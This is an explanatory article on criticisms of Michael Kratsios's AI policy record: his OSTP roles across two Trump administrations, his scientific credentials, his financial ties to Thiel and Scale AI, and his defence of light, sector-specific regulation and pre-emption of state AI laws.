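# Criticisms of Michael Kratsios's AI policy record and his responses

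## His AI policy in the first and second Trump administrations

Michael Kratsios (born 1986) is an American political adviser and former technology executive. He directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and is President Donald Trump's science adviser. He also worked on artificial intelligence policy throughout Trump's first administration. Critics say he lacks scientific training, is too close to the industry he oversees and favours deregulation. Some also say he neglects catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm from misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. How much these criticisms apply to him and how much to the administration depends on the posts he held, the powers they gave him and who else made the decisions.

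Kratsios came to government in 2017 from the investment firms of Peter Thiel, with a politics degree, and worked at the company Scale AI between the two administrations. He has held these public offices:

| Office | Period |
|---|---|
| Deputy US Chief Technology Officer | March 2017 to August 2019 |
| US Chief Technology Officer (CTO), an official within OSTP who advises on technology | August 2019 to January 2021 |
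| Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's research chief | July 2020 to January 2021, alongside the CTO post |
| Science adviser to the president | Since January 2025 |
| Director of OSTP | Since March 2025 |

In 2017 and 2018 Kratsios had more influence than a deputy normally would, because the CTO's post was empty, most of the CTO's staff had left, and OSTP had no Senate-confirmed director. He was one of three people who ran the office until January 2019, when Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist, became director. Kratsios ranked below him for the rest of Trump's first term. The Senate confirmed Kratsios as CTO by unanimous consent in 2019 and as OSTP director by 74 votes to 25 in 2025.

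### What OSTP can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president and to lead work across federal agencies on science policy and research budgets. It has about 150 staff. It cannot license products, refuse exports, fine companies or write rules that bind them. Congress has given those powers to other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices and the Commerce Department for exports of advanced chips.

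OSTP works at an earlier stage. Its staff help to draft orders for the president to sign, bring agencies together to agree on a common position and, with the White House budget office, tell agencies each year which research to favour. A president's order binds the agencies, but an agency needs its own legal authority to bind anyone else. In *AI've Got a Plan*, his written statement to a Senate subcommittee that September, Kratsios (2025) said that OSTP was coordinating how agencies carried out the administration's AI strategy and "actively supporting" the Commerce Department on exports.

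Someone else made the formal decisions, so critics who hold Kratsios responsible for a rule, or for the lack of one, are usually criticizing advice he gave and positions he defended.

### The first term

The White House held a summit on AI for American industry on 10 May 2018, with more than 100 executives, academics and officials. Kratsios told them that the government would not try to solve problems that did not exist, and would not limit itself with international commitments based on fear of the worst case. The White House also set up a committee of senior research officials to coordinate federal work on AI.

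Kratsios led the American AI Initiative, the first Trump administration's national AI strategy, which Trump began by executive order on 11 February 2019. Trump told agencies to prioritise AI research in their budgets, give researchers more access to federal data and computing power, and train workers. He also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan for technical standards. The order provided no new funding. A year later the White House proposed doubling non-defence spending on AI research within two years, in a budget that would have cut federal research spending overall. Congress wrote much of the Initiative into law in the National AI Initiative Act, part of a defence bill that Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons. The bill became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode the veto.

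The 2019 order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and reviews their rules, 180 days to write guidance on regulating AI, but the guidance took 21 months. Kratsios promoted a draft in January 2020, and Russell Vought, OMB's director, issued the final memorandum, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020. It sets out ten principles for agencies to apply to AI in the private sector and does not cover the government's own use of AI. Four are ordinary good practice in American rule-making: public participation, sound scientific information, cost-benefit analysis, and coordination between agencies. The other six are public trust in AI, risk assessment, flexibility, fairness and non-discrimination, disclosure and transparency, and safety and security.

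Under the memorandum, an agency should first ask whether existing rules already deal with the problem. If they do not, it should consider alternatives to a new rule, such as guidance for one sector, pilot programmes or voluntary standards. If it does regulate, it should decide which risks are acceptable instead of trying to remove them all, and should compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. Vought warned agencies against holding AI to so high a standard that society loses its benefits. Under this sector-specific approach, the agency already responsible for a field, such as medicine or aviation, regulates AI in that field, and there is no general AI law.

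Two details of the memorandum matter for later disputes. Vought wrote that agencies might sometimes use their authority against burdensome and inconsistent state laws, so the idea of pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, was present in 2020. He also excluded "general" AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across many kinds of task, as too theoretical. The memorandum had little practical effect. Agencies had until May 2021, when Joe Biden was president, to publish plans for following the guidance, and only a handful did.

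The first administration joined two international efforts on AI. In May 2019, the United States and 41 other countries adopted the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The signatories agreed that AI should benefit people, respect human rights and fairness, and be transparent, robust and safe, and that someone should be accountable for it. The principles are not legally binding. Kratsios represented the United States in Paris and welcomed the text.

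The administration was more reluctant to join the Global Partnership on AI. France and Canada had proposed it as a forum where governments and experts would study the responsible use of AI. For more than a year, the United States was the only member of the G7 group of large democracies to stay out, because the administration feared the forum would lead to heavy regulation. It changed its mind in May 2020, when Kratsios and Droegemeier hosted a G7 meeting on technology. Kratsios justified the decision by arguing that democracies needed to agree on shared values because the Chinese government was using AI for surveillance and control.

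### The second term

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office and ordered a new strategy three days later. The resulting AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, contains more than 90 recommended federal actions. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists the plan's three pillars as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security.

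The first pillar covers research, the removal of regulations and the use of AI in government and business. The second covers data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories and the workers to build them. The third combines exports to allies with controls on what reaches China. Trump signed three executive orders on the day of publication, and Kratsios matched them to the pillars in his Senate statement. One concerned what Trump called "woke AI" in federal purchasing, one sped up permits for data centres, and one promoted exports.

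The administration hopes to compete through its export order, under which the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. Selected packages can get federal help, including financing. Kratsios told the senators that foreign adoption of American AI mattered as much for keeping the lead as having the best frontier models, the most capable at a given time. By this reasoning, a country that builds its hospitals and ministries on American systems is unlikely to switch to Chinese ones.

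The document described here that is most clearly Kratsios's own is a memorandum the White House published in April 2026. In it, he accused China of "exploiting American expertise and innovation" by taking US AI technology.

### How the two terms compare

Kratsios claimed in his Senate statement that the Action Plan was "a giant leap furthering the first steps President Trump took" in 2018 with the American AI Initiative. The Initiative actually began in February 2019; he may have had the May 2018 summit in mind. He also said that the United States had a comfortable lead in AI in 2020 but that the gap had narrowed significantly by 2024, so a renewed effort was necessary. He gave no figures for either year. His claim that the Plan continued the first administration's work holds better on some subjects than on others.

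The continuity between the two terms is strongest on the regulation of companies. In both, the administration opposed a general AI law, left the subject to existing agencies and preferred voluntary measures. The language of 2020 was more balanced. Fairness and non-discrimination was one of Vought's ten principles, while the Action Plan includes a recommendation that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The second administration has also used more forceful means. Vought had mentioned conflicting state laws only in passing, but in December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed specifically at state AI laws. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when AI executives came to the White House in September 2026 to sign a safety accord, Vice President JD Vance praised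 the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them, which would also have fit Kratsios's position in 2018.

The second Trump administration has kept the first's aims for AI research and adoption but pursued them on a larger scale. The first-term programme was mostly about research priorities, data and training. The second adds data centres, power supply and the Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025 and uses the Energy Department's laboratories and supercomputers to apply AI to science. Kratsios has overall charge of the mission and also chairs the White House task force on AI education. In June 2026, according to IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026), he called AI a "magical technology" whose benefits depended on ordinary Americans being able to understand it. Less flatteringly, the White House again protected AI in a budget that cut other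 science. Its proposal for 2026 kept AI research funding level but would have cut the National Science Foundation, a main funder of university research, by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut.

His claim fits international agreements worst. The first Trump administration joined the OECD Principles and the Global Partnership, but the second refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In September 2025 Kratsios rejected calls at the United Nations for international regulation of AI. The administration now prefers bilateral agreements, and Kratsios signed technology deals with Japan and South Korea that October. The two terms differ less than these events suggest. Kratsios had spoken against commitments founded on fear in 2018, neither the Principles nor the Partnership could bind the United States, and he has not supported binding international rules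 in either term. But in 2019 and 2020 he thought it worth agreeing on common principles with a large group of countries, and even joining a body he had distrusted, if that helped against China. The second administration has shown much less interest in doing so.

Kratsios has treated China as the main rival in both terms, but his focus has changed with the technology. In the first term his main target was Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. He attacked its ties to the Chinese government and supported federal money for rural phone companies to replace its products. By April 2025 he had a three-part programme: protect American intellectual property, keep adversaries out of US infrastructure and supply chains, and enforce export controls. The 2026 memorandum follows from the aim of protecting intellectual property. The administration as a whole has been less consistent than Kratsios.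 In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were more powerful than anything it could legally sell there before. The decision was Trump's, and the Commerce Department handles the licences.

Kratsios is right that the Action Plan continues the first term's view of regulation, its promotion of AI and its rivalry with China. But he leaves out how far the administration has turned from shared international principles, and how much of the new programme, including power stations and export finance, had no real counterpart in 2019.

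### How much of the policy is his

Much of the first Trump administration's AI policy was Kratsios's work. For a time he was almost the only political appointee working on technology in the White House, and he led the American AI Initiative and spoke for it abroad. But Trump signed the executive order that created the initiative, and Russell Vought issued the guidance on regulating AI.

In the second term, Kratsios has shared the work on AI policy from the start. Trump told three officials to write the Action Plan: the science adviser, the national security adviser and David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed its introduction. Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, did much of the drafting. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram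 Krishnan is stepping down*, also credits Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, with shaping the plan. Kratsios told the Senate that Trump had made global dominance in AI a mandate for his time at OSTP.

Sacks gave up the czar's post in March 2026, and Krishnan was due to leave at the end of June. Sacks kept arguing the same case after leaving the post, warning in June that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Their departures left Kratsios as the most prominent AI official in the White House who had worked on the plan, and he might have been expected to take over the portfolio.

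On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026), Vance and the secretaries of defence and the treasury will also serve, and Sacks will advise from outside. Kratsios is not among these leaders or members.

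The appointment gives Clayton the lead in broad discussions of technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). How much power he gains is less clear. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority or budget. Some of its leaders have their own authority, however. Ferguson's commission, for example, was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which OSTP could not have done. By mid-October the force had adopted its charter, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It told AI companies to report incidents and has 120 days to produce a report on risks and opportunities, according to Riley and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

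The change of personnel has not so far changed the policy. Under the charter, as Riley quotes it, the force must plan for threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", and Clayton has rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Light regulation was the president's policy before Clayton arrived and has continued since Sacks left the job, which suggests that the preference is not peculiar to Kratsios.

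Kratsios remains OSTP director and science adviser, and his latest known AI assignment is narrow. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the existing one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The existing definition comes from the National AI Initiative Act, which grew out of his first-term programme, and its wording is almost identical to that of the OECD Principles he welcomed in 2019.

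## His scientific credentials and ties to the technology industry

Critics say that Kratsios knows too little science to advise a president on it, and that he is too close to technology companies to advise on them independently. His years in business are relevant to both complaints, because his supporters count them as experience and his critics see them as a reason for distrust.

Kratsios earned a politics degree at Princeton in 2008, with a thesis on the economy and voting in Greece. He has no degree in science or engineering.

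### An office without a scientist, 2017 to 2019

The first complaints were mostly about unfilled jobs. Cecilia Kang and Michael Shear reported in The New York Times' *Trump Leaves Science Jobs Vacant, Troubling Critics* (2017) that in March 2017 the CTO's staff was about to fall from 24 people to one. Kratsios was the only person Trump had hired for the office. He and his remaining colleagues did not regularly join the president's daily briefings, although OSTP staff had done so under Barack Obama. Kumar Garg, a former OSTP adviser, said the administration was "flying blind" on science and technology. Another former adviser, Phil Larson, feared that Trump would have nobody to advise him in a catastrophe. Vinton Cerf, one of the chief architects of the internet, worried about the long-term consequences for research.

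A White House official replied that Trump was still reviewing candidates and would soon have a new staff. Some conservatives saw no harm in the vacancies. James Carafano, who advised Trump's transition team, had argued in 2016 that OSTP largely duplicated expertise elsewhere in government and that Congress should abolish it.

Neal Lane, a physicist who had been Bill Clinton's science adviser, wrote in the same newspaper in January 2018 that Kratsios was "a technologically inexperienced Silicon Valley financier" with only a politics degree. The blog post *Technology is not the same as science* (2025) reproduces the remark. A month after Lane's piece, Waldman (2018) reported in *Will Trump name a scientist?* that a 31-year-old politics graduate was doing a job previously held by some of the country's top scientists.

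Lane told Waldman he worried about emergencies such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill or an Ebola outbreak, which come without warning and leave the president with conflicting advice from cabinet secretaries. Lane said the president needs someone he trusts to sort through that advice and explain what the science supports. Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, suspected that the administration had left the post vacant because it did not want a scientist objecting while it rolled back regulations and health protections. A group of Democratic senators, including Cory Booker and Ed Markey, complained that OSTP had lacked leaders when three hurricanes struck the United States in 2017. Rush Holt, a physicist who then led the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told Government Executive's *Science in the Age of Trump* (2018) that scientists could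 manage without a science adviser, but the officials making policy would benefit from one.

The White House replied that Kratsios ran OSTP jointly with its deputy chief of staff, Ted Wackler, and its general counsel, Rachael Leonard. But their jobs were administrative and legal, so the reply did not address the complaint that no scientist was in charge.

Waldman also criticised Kratsios for telling *The Wall Street Journal* that the climate was changing and that he did not think anyone disputed it. Waldman called this an administration talking point that played down the human role. The remark shows Kratsios keeping to the administration's position, but it is weak evidence about how well he understood the subject.

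Trump was responsible for the vacancy, and most of these critics directed their complaints at him. *Policy-fluent meteorologist is Trump's nominee to lead OSTP* (Ambrose, Thomas and Wolfe, 2018) reports that he took nearly 600 days to announce a nominee, Kelvin Droegemeier, whom leading scientists widely praised. Droegemeier was in the post when the Covid-19 pandemic brought the kind of emergency that Lane had feared.

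Some of the criticism continued when Trump nominated Kratsios as CTO in March 2019. According to BloombergQuint's *Trump Finally Names a U.S. CTO*, sceptics cited his youth and the long vacancy as signs that the administration was indifferent to science, but the White House disputed this. The chief executives of Microsoft and IBM welcomed the administration's technology policies, and IBM's Ginni Rometty called the nomination "great news". Both companies sold technologies that Kratsios was promoting, so their approval is better evidence of his standing in the industry than of his knowledge.

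### The first OSTP nominee without a doctorate

The complaint returned in January 2025, when Trump formally nominated Kratsios as director of OSTP. He was the first nominee for the post without a doctorate. *Why Trump Picked a Science Adviser Who Isn’t a Scientist*, by William Broad in The New York Times, described the choice as a clear break with tradition. Michael Lubell, a physics professor at the City College of New York, told Broad it was "an utter disaster". He said that climate science was dead, feared for biomedical research and predicted the decline of American science as a whole. Other experts warned of cuts to the health and physical sciences.

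Lane had changed his mind. He told Broad that in 2018 he could not have taken account of what Kratsios went on to do, and that technology now mattered much more to the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s science adviser pick pivots agenda’s focus away from climate* (2025) quoted him as saying that Kratsios had "experience that could be more important than a Ph.D." Droegemeier praised Kratsios's vision and joked that knowing Kratsios had made him want a politics degree. Droegemeier's opinion deserves some weight because he was a scientist and had been Kratsios's superior at OSTP, though both had served in the same administration.

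When the Senate Commerce Committee asked Kratsios in a written questionnaire what qualified him, he described his years leading technology policy at OSTP, his work on the laws that set up national programmes for AI and quantum research, and his time overseeing the Pentagon's $60 billion research budget. He added that four years at Scale AI equipped him to "bridge the gap between government and industry". He did not claim to be a scientist. He held the Pentagon job for six months in an acting capacity, but few people had worked on federal AI policy for as long as he had.

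Kratsios also had technical colleagues. Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* reports that Trump chose the computer scientist Lynne Parker to run the president's council of science advisers. Ethan Klein, who now holds Kratsios's old post of CTO, spent five years as a graduate research assistant at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to his financial disclosure in ProPublica's *Ethan A. Klein*. Such colleagues can supply much of the knowledge a director lacks, if he listens to them and can tell when they are wrong.

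The White House budget for 2026 showed that Lubell and the others were right to expect proposals for cuts. But a better-qualified adviser might not have prevented them. Trump had proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health by 18 per cent in 2017, when OSTP had no director, and he proposed cutting federal research again in 2020, when Droegemeier was director. The proposed cuts seem to have depended more on the president's priorities than on his adviser's education.

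### What each post requires

How much a science degree matters depends on the post. The table compares Kratsios with others who have held his two main jobs.

| Post | Holder | Training and earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| CTO | Aneesh Chopra | Public health and public policy; Virginia's secretary of technology |
| CTO | Todd Park | Economics; founder of health technology companies |
| CTO | Megan Smith | Mechanical engineering; Google executive |
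| CTO | Michael Kratsios | Politics; investment firms |
| OSTP director | John Marburger | Physicist; head of a national laboratory |
| OSTP director | John Holdren | Physicist; Harvard professor |
| OSTP director | Kelvin Droegemeier | Meteorologist; university vice president for research |
| OSTP director | Arati Prabhakar | Applied physicist; head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency |
| OSTP director | Michael Kratsios | Politics; technology policy and Scale AI |

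Kratsios's lack of a science degree was not unusual for a CTO. The previous deputy CTO, Alexander Macgillivray, had been Twitter's general counsel, as FedTech (2017) noted. Kratsios's career in investment was a novelty in 2017. Obama had preferred people from technology companies and long-serving government executives, according to Nextgov's *White House Selects Deputy CTO From Peter Thiel’s Rolodex* (2017). Critics who called Kratsios unqualified in the first term were judging him by the standards of a director's job that he was partly doing but did not hold.

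As director, he is a clear exception. No director has been expert in every field of science the job covers. Droegemeier, for example, was a meteorologist advising on a pandemic. But a career in research gives a director practice in weighing evidence and direct knowledge of how laboratories and grants work, and Kratsios has to rely on other people for much of this. The gap matters most in subjects such as medicine and climate science, where he has little experience. It matters less in AI policy, which he has worked on for most of his career, although even there he depends on others to settle disputes about what AI systems can do.

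### The confirmation votes

In his questionnaire, Kratsios cited the Senate's unanimous consent to his appointment as CTO. The Senate confirmed him as director by 74 votes to 25 (Axios, 2025). Republicans held 53 seats at the time, so at least 21 of the votes for him came from outside Trump's party.

The Senate's votes to confirm Kratsios do not show that senators considered him an expert. His confirmation by unanimous consent in 2019 means only that no senator objected, and the post had never required scientific training. In 2025, senators could have voted for him because they thought presidents should choose their own advisers, or because they expected a worse alternative. Some questions at his hearing were about politics and money. He called it "common sense" to consider agencies for cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting programme, and deferred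 to the commerce secretary on whether to honour agreements made under a law that subsidises chip factories. The president alone appoints the science adviser, so the Senate had no say in his appointment to that role.

### The dispute over research funding

By 2026 some critics were focusing less on Kratsios's degree and more on his ideas about science. That July, Public Notice's *The "new science golden age" looks suspiciously like a grift* attacked his 123-page report to the president as contemptuous of expertise. A more detailed dispute followed an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, which *The New York Times* published on 22 October.

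Cole Donovan, a writer on science policy, summarised the interview and answered it. According to Donovan (2026), in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, it contained four main claims:

- American science policy rests on the government paying for basic research at universities, which companies then turn into products.
- Science is slowing down, so the private sector should take a larger part in it.
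- AI is changing research, and scientists and institutions must change with it to remain relevant.
- The government spends so much on research that the public should have more oversight of it.

Donovan replied that the first claim had described American research poorly for 80 years. Federal spending peaked in the late 1960s, when most of it went on development, the design of working products such as rockets. In the government's own laboratories, development still accounts for 74 per cent of the work and basic research for less than 10 per cent. Much public research was never meant for companies. Federal scientists have made maps, helped farmers cope with drought and worked on making fire hydrants reliable.

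On the second claim, Donovan doubted that science was slowing but accepted it for the sake of argument. Private investment already pays for about three-quarters of American research and development. Businesses fund a third of basic research, up from 19 per cent in 2000. Any slowdown has therefore happened while companies were paying for more of the research, which makes it harder to blame their limited role.

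The point about business funding is the stronger of the two. Figures for government laboratories are weak evidence about universities, where much of the federally funded work is basic research and the account Donovan attributes to Kratsios fits better. Donovan also agreed with Kratsios and Cowen that companies mostly fund research close to their own business. Few companies would have paid to study the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, without knowing that it could lead to treatments for obesity.

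Donovan disputed a view of research policy, and his objections would apply equally to a physicist who held it. He says the simplified story is common in science policy debates.

### His work for Peter Thiel and Scale AI

Kratsios spent most of his early career working for Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir and backed Trump in 2016. He joined Thiel's fund Clarium Capital as an associate in 2010, became its chief compliance officer the next year and was its chief financial officer in 2014 and 2015. From 2014 until he entered government in 2017, he was also a principal at Thiel Capital and Thiel's chief of staff. In 2021 and 2023, he gave $12,400 to the congressional campaigns of Blake Masters, another former Thiel employee.

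Kratsios oversaw military research at the Pentagon until January 2021, then joined Scale AI, a military contractor, as a managing director in March. Scale prepares the data that other companies use to train AI systems. Its clients have included Google, Meta, OpenAI and the US military, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. He stayed at Scale until he returned to the White House in January 2025.

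### His financial interests in office

An official has a financial conflict of interest when his decisions could affect his own money, whether or not he acts on it. American law forbids officials to take part in particular matters, such as a contract, that would directly affect their finances, but it generally does not stop them from working on broad policy. An official with shares in an AI company can therefore often legally help write a national AI strategy, even if the company stands to gain.

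At the start of the first Trump administration, Kratsios had a financial interest in the results of Thiel Capital, a technology investor. His disclosure, which ProPublica's *Michael John Kotsakas Kratsios* reproduces, lists a bonus that depended on the firm's results from 2013 to the end of 2017. He joined the White House in February 2017, so for about ten months he helped make technology policy while the firm's profits affected his bonus. He disclosed the arrangement, and the bonus came from a contract signed in 2013.

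His financial interest in Scale AI was larger. When Trump nominated him in 2025, Kratsios reported vested stock options worth between $1 million and $5 million, with seven years to exercise them. He also listed Scale shares in the same range, capital gains of $1 million to $5 million on them, and $751,000 in pay from the company, according to ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*. He had given up his unvested options.

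Scale shares rose sharply in value soon afterwards. Axios (2025) reported that Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay about $15 billion for 49 per cent of the company. That price valued the whole company at about $30 billion, more than twice the nearly $14 billion that Kratsios had mentioned in his Senate questionnaire. Anyone who still held Scale shares or options would have gained from the deal.

Kratsios no longer listed any by June 2026, when he signed his annual *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026). One of his bank accounts had meanwhile grown from the $1 million to $5 million range to the $5 million to $25 million range, and in August 2025 he had put at least $1 million into a stock market index fund. Those changes are consistent with a sale, but his disclosures do not give a date or price for one, so it remains unclear whether he profited from Meta's investment while in office. An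 OSTP ethics official and the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflict-of-interest rules across the executive branch, both certified the report, judging only whether the information in it complied with the law.

A separate impartiality rule covers former employers even after an official has sold his shares. For a year after leaving a company, he should normally stay out of contracts, grants and disputes in which it is a party, unless his agency authorises him to take part. For Kratsios, that year ended in January 2026. Klein's ethics agreement, published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, applies the same rule to his former employers, which also include Scale AI.

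The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) found weaknesses in how OSTP had enforced such rules, but mostly before Kratsios took charge. In a sample from 2024, about a third of staff filed their confidential disclosures late, and two new employees had conflicts that OSTP should have dealt with. The inspectors found no unaddressed conflicts in the 2025 disclosures.

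### Favouritism and shared outlook

The Revolving Door Project comes closest to suggesting that Kratsios used public office to help a company in which he had an interest, but its evidence does not prove favouritism. It points out that the Pentagon gave Scale seven contracts worth $12.3 million in the second term, and that Scale spent $3.2 million on lobbying while Kratsios worked there, partly to get more AI programmes into the annual defence bill. But OSTP does not award Pentagon contracts, and the Project identifies no step that Kratsios took to obtain these ones, which were small for a company worth billions. Nor does it identify a decision he made to benefit Thiel.

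The evidence that Kratsios shares the industry's outlook is much better. He presented his work at Scale to senators as a reason to appoint him. He also led the Tech Force, a programme that brings about 1,000 technologists into government for two years, many from companies such as Google, Meta and Palantir. With David Sacks, he chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the main panel of outside experts advising Trump on science. All but one of the 13 members Trump named in 2026 were leading technology executives, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. The executives included Mark Zuckerberg, whose company owns almost half of Scale.

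Trump chose the council's members, so Kratsios is not solely responsible for its make-up. But its membership makes his lack of scientific training more important. A director who relies on others for technical judgement needs some advisers with no stake in the outcome, and this council has few. Executives can give him expert advice on how AI works and what regulation would cost them, but they have less reason to dwell on the harm their products might do. This could influence Kratsios even if he owned no shares, and neither his disclosures nor the conflict rules would reveal it.

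## Deregulation and his defence of it

Critics who call Kratsios a deregulator may mean any of three policies: the government declining to pass a general AI law, removing or suspending its existing rules, or stopping the states from making their own. Kratsios has supported all three, though not all from the start.

| Policy | What it means in practice | Kratsios's support |
|---|---|---|
| No general AI law | The agency responsible for each field regulates AI in that field | In both terms |
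| Fewer existing rules | Agencies repeal rules, or waive them so that companies can test products | For drones in the first term, and for AI since 2025 |
| Pre-emption of state laws | Federal law displaces the states' rules on AI | In public since at least September 2025 |

Kratsios supports some regulation. He has called for strict export controls and for work with Congress on online privacy. He also defends the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act requires online platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours.

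### The "spirit of fear" speech

Kratsios gave his first public speech after his confirmation as OSTP director on 14 April 2025, to a couple of hundred investors, entrepreneurs, researchers and officials at a retreat in Austin, Texas (Mathews, 2025). He said the Biden administration had been "led by a spirit of fear rather than promise". *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025) shows that he meant its technology policy as a whole. He also accused it of protecting American technology poorly, so he was criticising it for too little control over rivals as well as too much control at home.

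Kratsios named no AI rule that had done harm. His examples were nuclear power, supersonic aircraft, high-speed rail and flying cars, and he blamed their problems on regulations of the 1970s that had grown steadily tighter. He wanted officials to review existing rules and ask "whom they really protect and what they really cost". Nuclear power is a fair example of how regulation can hold a technology back for decades, but it is weak evidence about Biden's record on AI, because Biden never set up a licensing system for AI like the one for reactors.

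Kratsios later made a fuller case to Congress, based on the premises that existing agencies can regulate AI, that differing state laws burden companies, and that slower American adoption helps China.

### Can existing agencies regulate AI?

At a Senate hearing on 10 September 2025, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, suggested that a national AI law might include risk assessments, disclosure to users and privacy protections. Kratsios replied that regulation should be "use case and sector specific, not broad and sweeping" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). He said the Food and Drug Administration needs different rules for a diagnostic tool than the Transportation Department needs for a self-driving car, and both already know their fields. He warned that a single law would lead to the same "pretty sad situation" as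 in the European Union. The EU's AI Act is less uniform than he suggested, since it puts the strictest duties on particular uses, such as hiring and medical devices.

He made the same case to a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he could see a scenario in which sector-specific regulation was viable and necessary. He had already told Hickenlooper that he had advocated it for many years, so this was hardly a concession, but it counts against the criticism that he wants no AI regulation at all.

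The approach works best for products with an obvious regulator. A general chatbot can give medical advice, write software and produce fake photographs, and no single agency is responsible for it. Hickenlooper pointed out that helping people recognise AI-generated content was a general problem. Kratsios agreed that it mattered, but offered only to keep funding research on it.

In May 2026, the journalist Julia Boorstin asked Kratsios where chatbots fit in. He said that the FDA would regulate a language model applied to health and that existing criminal law covered crimes committed with a chatbot (transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Part 1*). In his view, officials should start with existing law and then ask what to add. This is only a partial answer, because the FDA regulates medical devices and companies do not usually sell a general chatbot as one, even if millions of people ask it about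 their symptoms.

Shortly before the January hearing, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexual images of people without their consent, some of them of children, while federal agencies were paying to use it. At the hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked whether Kratsios had done anything to stop agencies using Grok until xAI fixed the problem. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, records his reply that he had no part in purchasing. He said misuse called for accountability and "not necessarily blanket restrictions", and that agencies should remove employees who misused the tool. Lofgren, who had asked about the developer's responsibility rather than the user's, objected that the government would still be paying Musk before he had built any barrier to misuse.

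Kratsios cited the Take It Down Act as proof that the administration would accept guardrails. The Act fits his preference for narrow laws against particular harms. It also shows that existing agencies and laws had left a gap that Congress needed to fill.

### Do differing state laws hurt small companies most?

Kratsios told the senators that "a patchwork of state regulations is anti-innovation" because it favours large companies with "armies of lawyers". In January he said that 50 sets of rules would benefit the "deep-pocketed large, Big Tech companies", and he repeated the point in May. His reasoning is plausible, because finding out what 50 states require costs a company of ten people almost as much as a company of ten thousand, and the smaller company has less money to pay for it.

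But he gave no estimate of the cost at either hearing, and the cost depends on whom a law covers. California's law on frontier models applies only to the largest developers, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains, so it places little direct burden on start-ups. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending applied much more widely, and fits his argument better. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, told him that blocking state laws was "another handout to billionaire tech bros". xAI, a large company, later sued over Colorado's law, though a law that burdens a large company can still hurt small ones more.

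Democrats also objected that somebody has to protect the public while Congress does nothing. Don Beyer of Virginia said that a bipartisan House task force had produced about 80 proposals on AI and Congress had passed one, the Take It Down Act. Meanwhile, he said, Colorado was acting against discrimination in hiring, New York required companies to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, and Florida was banning apps that make fake nude images. Lofgren said, though, that California's governor had rightly vetoed some bills that went too far.

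The two sides were closer than their exchanges suggested. Beyer accepted that states should not create chaos once a meaningful national framework existed. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairing the hearing, thought states should have a role but the federal government should define its own first. The main disagreement was over what should happen before Congress acts. Kratsios's position is weakest on this point, because blocking state laws without a federal one would leave some harms with no specific rule.

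### Does slower adoption help China?

Kratsios's third premise comes from his experience with Huawei in the first term. He told the House subcommittee that he had spent "far too long" travelling to warn other governments about its equipment, but that his warnings came too late. He fears the same with AI and warned the senators that developers abroad might build on "adversary models running on adversary chips". In May he defined winning the AI race as "adoption, adoption, adoption". On this view, a rule that slows the use of AI at home also weakens American companies abroad.

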